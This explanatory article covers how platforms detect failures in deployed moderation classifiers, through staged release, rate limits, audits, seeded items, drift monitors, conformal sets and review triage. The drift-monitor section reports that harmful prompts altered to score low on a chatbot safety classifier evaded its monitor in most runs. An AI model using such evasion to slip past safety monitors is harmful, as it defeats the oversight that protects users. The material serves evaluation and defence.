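Shadow mode also doesn't test what happens after a verdict. Discord's image matching would have produced a normal number of false matches in shadow mode, and no bans. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automating work on the code-hosting site, similarly says that reading a program's proposed actions is usually enough to judge whether they are sensible, but that testing the actions themselves requires letting the program carry them out somewhere.

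### Release in steps

The next step is to let the classifier act on a small share of accounts, such as 1%. This can reveal faults in bans, notices, reversals and appeals while harming few people. The accounts should be chosen at random, because a trial in one country can't reveal failures in languages that people there don't use.

Rare faults are easy to miss in a limited release. Discord's bug caused about 130 wrongful bans a day, so a 1% release would have caused one or two a day. Nobody would have noticed them in the totals, but a daily search for bans over cleared images should have found the first one.

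Small losses of accuracy are also hard to detect. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments that compare users who get a change with users who don't. They point out that experimenters often care about small changes in how much violating content people see, but that measuring this directly in each group tends to miss them. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and a new classifier raises that share to 0.11%, an experiment needs about 1.6 million labelled views in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, compared with about 23,500 if the share doubles.

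Once a system is fully released, limiting how often it may act can contain a sudden fault. Wikipedia has such a limit for its edit filters, which are rules volunteers write to warn editors, refuse edits or block accounts. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for Wikipedia's software, the software disables a filter's dangerous actions if somebody changed the filter within the last day and it matches 5% of recent edits. The programmer who added the limit reasoned that a filter matching 30% of all edits is probably broken.

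The limit has not always worked as people expected. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017) describes a filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia that matched 12% of edits. The software displayed a notice that it had disabled the filter, but the filter kept refusing edits, and new and anonymous users made no edits for almost a month. According to another Wikimedia Phabricator entry, the limit turns off only severe actions such as blocks, which is probably why the filter kept refusing edits. Warnings and refused edits, which are much more common, continue until a person steps in.

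A limit set at a fixed percentage also can't catch a fault as rare as Discord's. A limit based on the usual number of actions is more sensitive. If a platform normally bans 1,000 accounts a day and the number varies only by chance, 130 extra bans are about four standard deviations above normal. On a platform that normally bans 10,000, the same increase is only 1.3 standard deviations and would not stand out. Real numbers vary more than this because spam comes in waves. A genuine wave can also trigger the limit just when the classifier is most useful, so it may be better to pause only the harshest actions and alert a person.

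### Undoing decisions in bulk

Once somebody finds a fault, the operator has to reverse its effects. Microsoft has had to do this several times with Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. In 2024 the service mistook emails containing images for malware and quarantined them. SC Media's *Microsoft resolves erroneous tagging of emails as malware* reports that Microsoft then released over 99% of the affected emails and sent them on automatically.

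In February 2026, an updated rule for spotting dangerous links quarantined legitimate messages, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. Recovery was slower this time, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* describes it as still incomplete about a week later. Recovery was possible in both cases because quarantine keeps the message, whereas a system that deletes posts immediately has nothing to restore.

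Reversing a faulty update's decisions in bulk requires a record of which version of the classifier made each one. The reversal also has to lift every resulting penalty, including strikes and bans. If the update removed 50,000 posts and 10,000 of them broke the rules, restoring everything would put those 10,000 back online. Running the previous version on all 50,000 would separate many of the good posts from the bad. Some consequences, such as a report to the police, can't be undone.

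### Random audits

Rate limits catch faults that change how often a system acts. Experts have to review a random sample of decisions, including those on posts that nobody flagged or reported, to find out how often a classifier is wrong when nothing looks unusual.

Failures are hard to catch after release when violations are rare. If 0.1% of passed posts are violations, a random sample of 2,000 contains about two on average, and roughly one sample in seven contains none. An auditor who finds two violations can conclude only that the true share is probably between 0.01% and 0.36%.

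Auditors can do better by drawing risky posts more often and then correcting for it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. Each post *j* gets a weight

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ × (*s*ⱼ + ε),

where *C* is the number of times people viewed it that day, *s* is a risk score from an existing classifier and ε is a small constant that gives even the safest-looking posts some chance of selection. The chance of drawing a post, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After labelling the sample, with *y* = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, Pinterest estimates the share of views that went to violating posts as

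Σ (*C*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ (*C*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

Dividing by *p* gives less weight to the posts that the method draws too often. To estimate the share of posts instead of views, an auditor can set every *C* to 1.

A simpler version with two groups shows the benefit. Suppose a million passed posts include 1,000 violations, and the 20,000 posts with the highest scores contain 900 of them. Auditors draw 1,000 posts from this risky group and 1,000 from the rest, so each sampled post represents 20 posts in the risky group and 980 in the other. They can expect to find 45 violations in the risky group, which represent 900. They will usually find none in the other group, but over many audits they would find an average of about 0.1 per audit, which represents about 100.

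The auditors now see about 45 violations instead of two, and the typical error in their estimate falls from about 700 violations to 340. A plain random sample would need about 8,700 posts to match that precision. Precision improves much less than the number of violations seen, because a single violation from the low-risk group adds 980 to the estimate. The auditors should also overlook violations less often, since people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare.

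At Pinterest, the method raised the share of violations in the sample between six and eleven times, depending on the policy. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, it narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%. Raising the risk score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample much more on the riskiest posts, made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. When they made the risk scores much less accurate, as might happen if the content changed, the range widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. An audit can therefore use risk scores from the classifier it is checking.

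Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Meta's *Prevalence metric* gives an example result of 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 views to produce a range that narrow.

Labels on this scale usually have to come from a machine. Pinterest has a language model label the posts, and people recheck a random subset. Small labelling errors distort the result when violations are rare, but auditors can correct for them if they know the labeller's false positive rate *f* and recall *r*:

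true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With a false positive rate *f* of 0.1% and a detection rate *r* of 90%, a measured share of 0.19% means a true share of 0.1%. This correction is only as accurate as the human labels used to estimate *f* and *r*. Without those labels, the audit would miss any errors that the language model shares with the classifier.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. When an alert goes off, the system labels the same posts again and experts check the violations that influenced the estimate most, because the labeller may have caused the apparent rise.

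### What appeals leave out

Appeals take a platform less work than audits because users point out the errors, but they reveal almost nothing about violating posts that stayed up. User reports catch only some of those posts. Dobi and colleagues note that people don't report material they went looking for, and that on Pinterest the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to how much violating content people saw.

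Appeals also miss errors that users don't or can't contest. Some users don't know they can appeal, some can't write well in the platform's language, and some Meta users couldn't get a second review. If a classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 30% of the first group appeal but only 3% of the second, the platform sees at most 300 of the errors affecting the first group and 30 of those affecting the second. A developer who trained the next classifier on successful appeals would mostly fix the errors that affect the first group.

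An audit of randomly sampled removals can measure this bias. If experts find 100 wrongful removals in the sample and users appealed eight of them, appeals reveal about 8% of the errors. Repeating the count for each language would show where users are least likely to appeal wrongful removals.

Appeals are still useful for finding new kinds of error, because a few successful appeals about similar pictures can expose a fault long before it shows up in an average. Someone has to read the appeals together to notice the pattern.

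### Test items with known answers

A platform can also mix test posts, which engineers call seeded items, into its live traffic or its reviewers' queue. Experts have already decided the right answers for these posts.

Catching failures after release requires a trustworthy set of answers to check decisions against. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company uses to test both reviewers and language models. Experts label every item and tie each label to a specific version of the policy. To keep the set varied, a program looks for posts unlike those already in it and sends them to the experts. Tian and colleagues check whether the labellers in each group agree with the experts and with each other. If labellers agree with each other but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way.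 If they don't agree with each other, the policy may be unclear.

Violations make up about half of Pinterest's set for adult content, far more than in real traffic, so a labeller's score on the set doesn't estimate its error rate in use. Seeded items can detect a change in the system but, like a rerun of the original test, not a change in traffic. If a vendor replaces its model without announcing it, or an engineer edits a prompt, some verdicts on the seeded items will probably change. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same item, even three changed verdicts out of 500 prove that something is different, although accuracy has moved by 0.6 percentage points at most. If a language model's verdicts vary from run to run, the number of changes has to be compared with the usual number for that model. Dobi and colleagues found double-digit differences in recall between individual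 language models, and concluded that every model update needs such a test.

Testing reviewers who see the machine's verdict requires items with a deliberately wrong verdict attached. A reviewer who confirms most of these probably isn't checking the machine. The team can also run the pre-release harmless-picture test on the live system every day to check that the steps after the verdict still work.

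### Drift monitors

Audits and seeded items need labels. A drift monitor needs only the classifier's recent scores, which it compares with scores from an earlier period when the classifier was working well. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

*D* = max |*F*recent(*s*) − *F*reference(*s*)|,

where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*, and the maximum is over all values of *s*. If 80% of scores were below 0.2 in the earlier period and only 55% are now, the gap at 0.2 is 0.25. *D* is the largest such gap anywhere on the scale, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a set limit.

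*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested a monitor on four classifiers that screen requests to chatbots. The monitor compared each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as reworded harmful prompts or prompts in Singlish. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams in which nothing changed.

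In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without a change. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 13.2% failed because of false alarms. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, ranging from about 24 for one classifier on prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules to 94 for another on Singlish.

These results show that the monitor detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that correctly flagged every harmful prompt would also have set off the alarm. Accuracy can also fall with little change in scores. In the test by Xin and colleagues, a classifier missed more toxic comments while its average score barely moved. Leong also tried 22 harmful prompts altered to get a low score from one of the classifiers. That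 classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because low-scoring violations look just like harmless traffic.

Moderation is also harder than these tests because few new kinds of violation ever become common enough for the monitor with the 100-score window to detect reliably. In a simulation, it detected new material at least 80% of the time only when that material made up at least about 20% of the stream. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected new material at 4% of the stream, after about 930 prompts, but two runs gave different false-alarm rates on varied traffic.

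The monitor also raises false alarms, on 2% to 9.5% of unchanged streams depending on the classifier. A platform making 10 million decisions a day would process the equivalent of 20,000 such streams, so the same settings would produce 400 to 1,900 false alarms a day. It would need much longer windows or a higher limit. In another test, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added harmless prompts from other sources, including fiction and computer code. Resetting the limit on this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, so the reference period should include the full range of normal traffic.

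A single measure over all posts can also miss a change confined to one kind of abuse. Xin and colleagues therefore track several signals, such as the classifier's uncertainty and the share of comments that attack people's identity, and respond if any of them crosses its limit. Each extra signal adds false alarms. The most relevant signal is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses, but measuring it requires labels that a live system doesn't have straight away.

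After an alarm, Xin and colleagues retrain the classifier on a mix of likely misses, likely false positives and uncertain cases. This raised recall from 71% to 85% on their most difficult test, but for that test they already had the labels needed to choose the examples.

### Sets of labels instead of one verdict

Conformal methods use a small labelled sample to decide when a classifier's verdict is too uncertain to act on. The operator first scores each labelled post as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label. With 99 posts and a target of 90%, the operator sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new post, the method keeps every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no higher than the cutoff.

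Suppose the cutoff is 0.6. If the classifier gives a new post a 0.7 probability of violating the rules, the number for "violating" is 0.3, so that label stays. The number for "acceptable" is 0.7, so that label drops out, and the system can act. At a probability of 0.55, both labels stay and the post goes to a reviewer. If new posts come from the same source as the labelled ones, the labels that stay will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average.

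The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. In Leong's tests, the sets contained the right label about 90% of the time before the change, but only 18% to 40% on reworded harmful prompts. This is an extreme case, because the labelled sample was entirely harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. Giving more weight to the labelled prompts that most resembled the new ones raised the figure from 40% to 79% for one classifier, but by no more than 1.5 points for the other three.

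Zhou and colleagues start instead from a small labelled sample of current traffic. They use half of it to train a second model, called an audit model, to predict whether the classifier is right about an item, which is easier than relearning the whole task. They use the other half to set the cutoff. One version groups items by the audit model's estimate and chooses cutoffs that give the promised coverage in each group, so the prediction sets grow where the classifier is weak. If the audit model rates an item as reliable when the classifier is wrong about it, that item ends up in the wrong group and loses much of this protection.

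### Estimating departures from a policy

A similar idea can be used to correct verdicts as well as question them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) describes a wrapper for ready-made safety classifiers, whose training policy may differ from the operator's own. The wrapper reads the classifier's internal activity, estimates the probability that its verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and reverses the verdict if that probability is above one half. It uses one small model for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing a violation and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. Separate models did better than a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

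Sandoval and Topcu tested a wrapper around three classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations, with the largest rise from 78.7% to 92.0%. The wrapper caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. The share of safe items blocked fell in three combinations and rose by up to seven percentage points in the other three.

"Agreement with the policy" here means agreement with GPT-5-Nano, a small language model that applied the written policy. Its judgments matched the datasets' human labels about 92–93% of the time. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the verdicts against the human labels instead, two combinations that had started above that level got worse. The wrapper may therefore have passed on some of the language model's mistakes to the classifiers.

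The same estimates can be used to monitor drift, because a rise in the estimated probability of error is a more direct sign of lost accuracy than a change in raw scores. Sandoval and Topcu added ten categories of harmful material, one at a time, that the wrapper had not seen in training. The monitor detected all ten, but in the median case only once the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. Labelling some new cases and refitting the small models restored performance in 79 of 100 episodes, and in 87 with more labels, without retraining the classifier.

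The method needs access to the classifier's internal activity, so it doesn't work with a model that a vendor offers only as an online service. It can also miss a new kind of error if the estimates don't change.

### Which cases should people review first?

After any of these alarms, people have to read cases, and there are always more than they have time to read. One way to choose is to pick cases where two sources disagree.

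*The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, September 2026) reports what engineers found when they did this at GE Aerospace. A classifier read technicians' reports on faulty cockpit displays and predicted which parts the workshop would replace. The reference labels came from the stock system's record of parts issued. The prediction differed from the label in 168 of 1,279 repairs, and the engineers read all 168.

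| What the engineers concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The report supported the prediction, but the parts record differed | 126 |
| The classifier was wrong | 35 |
| The fault fitted none of the four permitted labels | 7 |

Three-quarters of the apparent errors were therefore conflicts between two records. In 61 of the 126, the technician had described a faulty part but the stock system showed no replacement. The engineers could see the classifier's prediction as they read, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also didn't read any of the repairs where the prediction matched the label, so they couldn't find cases where both were wrong.

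Ihshaish and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between classifiers could help choose which cases people review, using aviation safety reports from NASA. Each incident has an account by the person who reported it and a short summary by an analyst. Classifiers that read the two versions disagreed on 11.3% of incidents. Reviewing the 11% of incidents ranked highest by disagreement would find about 44% of the errors made by the classifier that read the summaries, compared with 38% for the incidents where it was least confident and 11% for a random choice. If people reviewed 30% of incidents, they would find 78% of the errors using disagreement and 74% using low confidence.

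The analysts who wrote the summaries also assigned the labels, and the researchers had balanced the two categories artificially, so the figures may not hold for a live queue. Even so, more than half of the errors were in incidents where the two classifiers agreed. Their shared verdict was correct in 93.1% of those incidents, so checking for disagreement would have missed errors in about six of every 100 incidents overall.

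Disagreement between two systems is a poor sign of failure when they make the same mistakes, as similar language models often do. It is also inefficient when the second system is much weaker. If one classifier is wrong on 2% of posts and the other on 20%, independently, they disagree on about 21% of posts, and the better one is wrong in about one in 13 of those. A rise in disagreement might mean only that the weaker system has got worse.

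The rate of disagreement between two classifiers can also stay the same while both fail, for example when a platform revises its policy and updates neither. A random audit under the new policy would find those errors.
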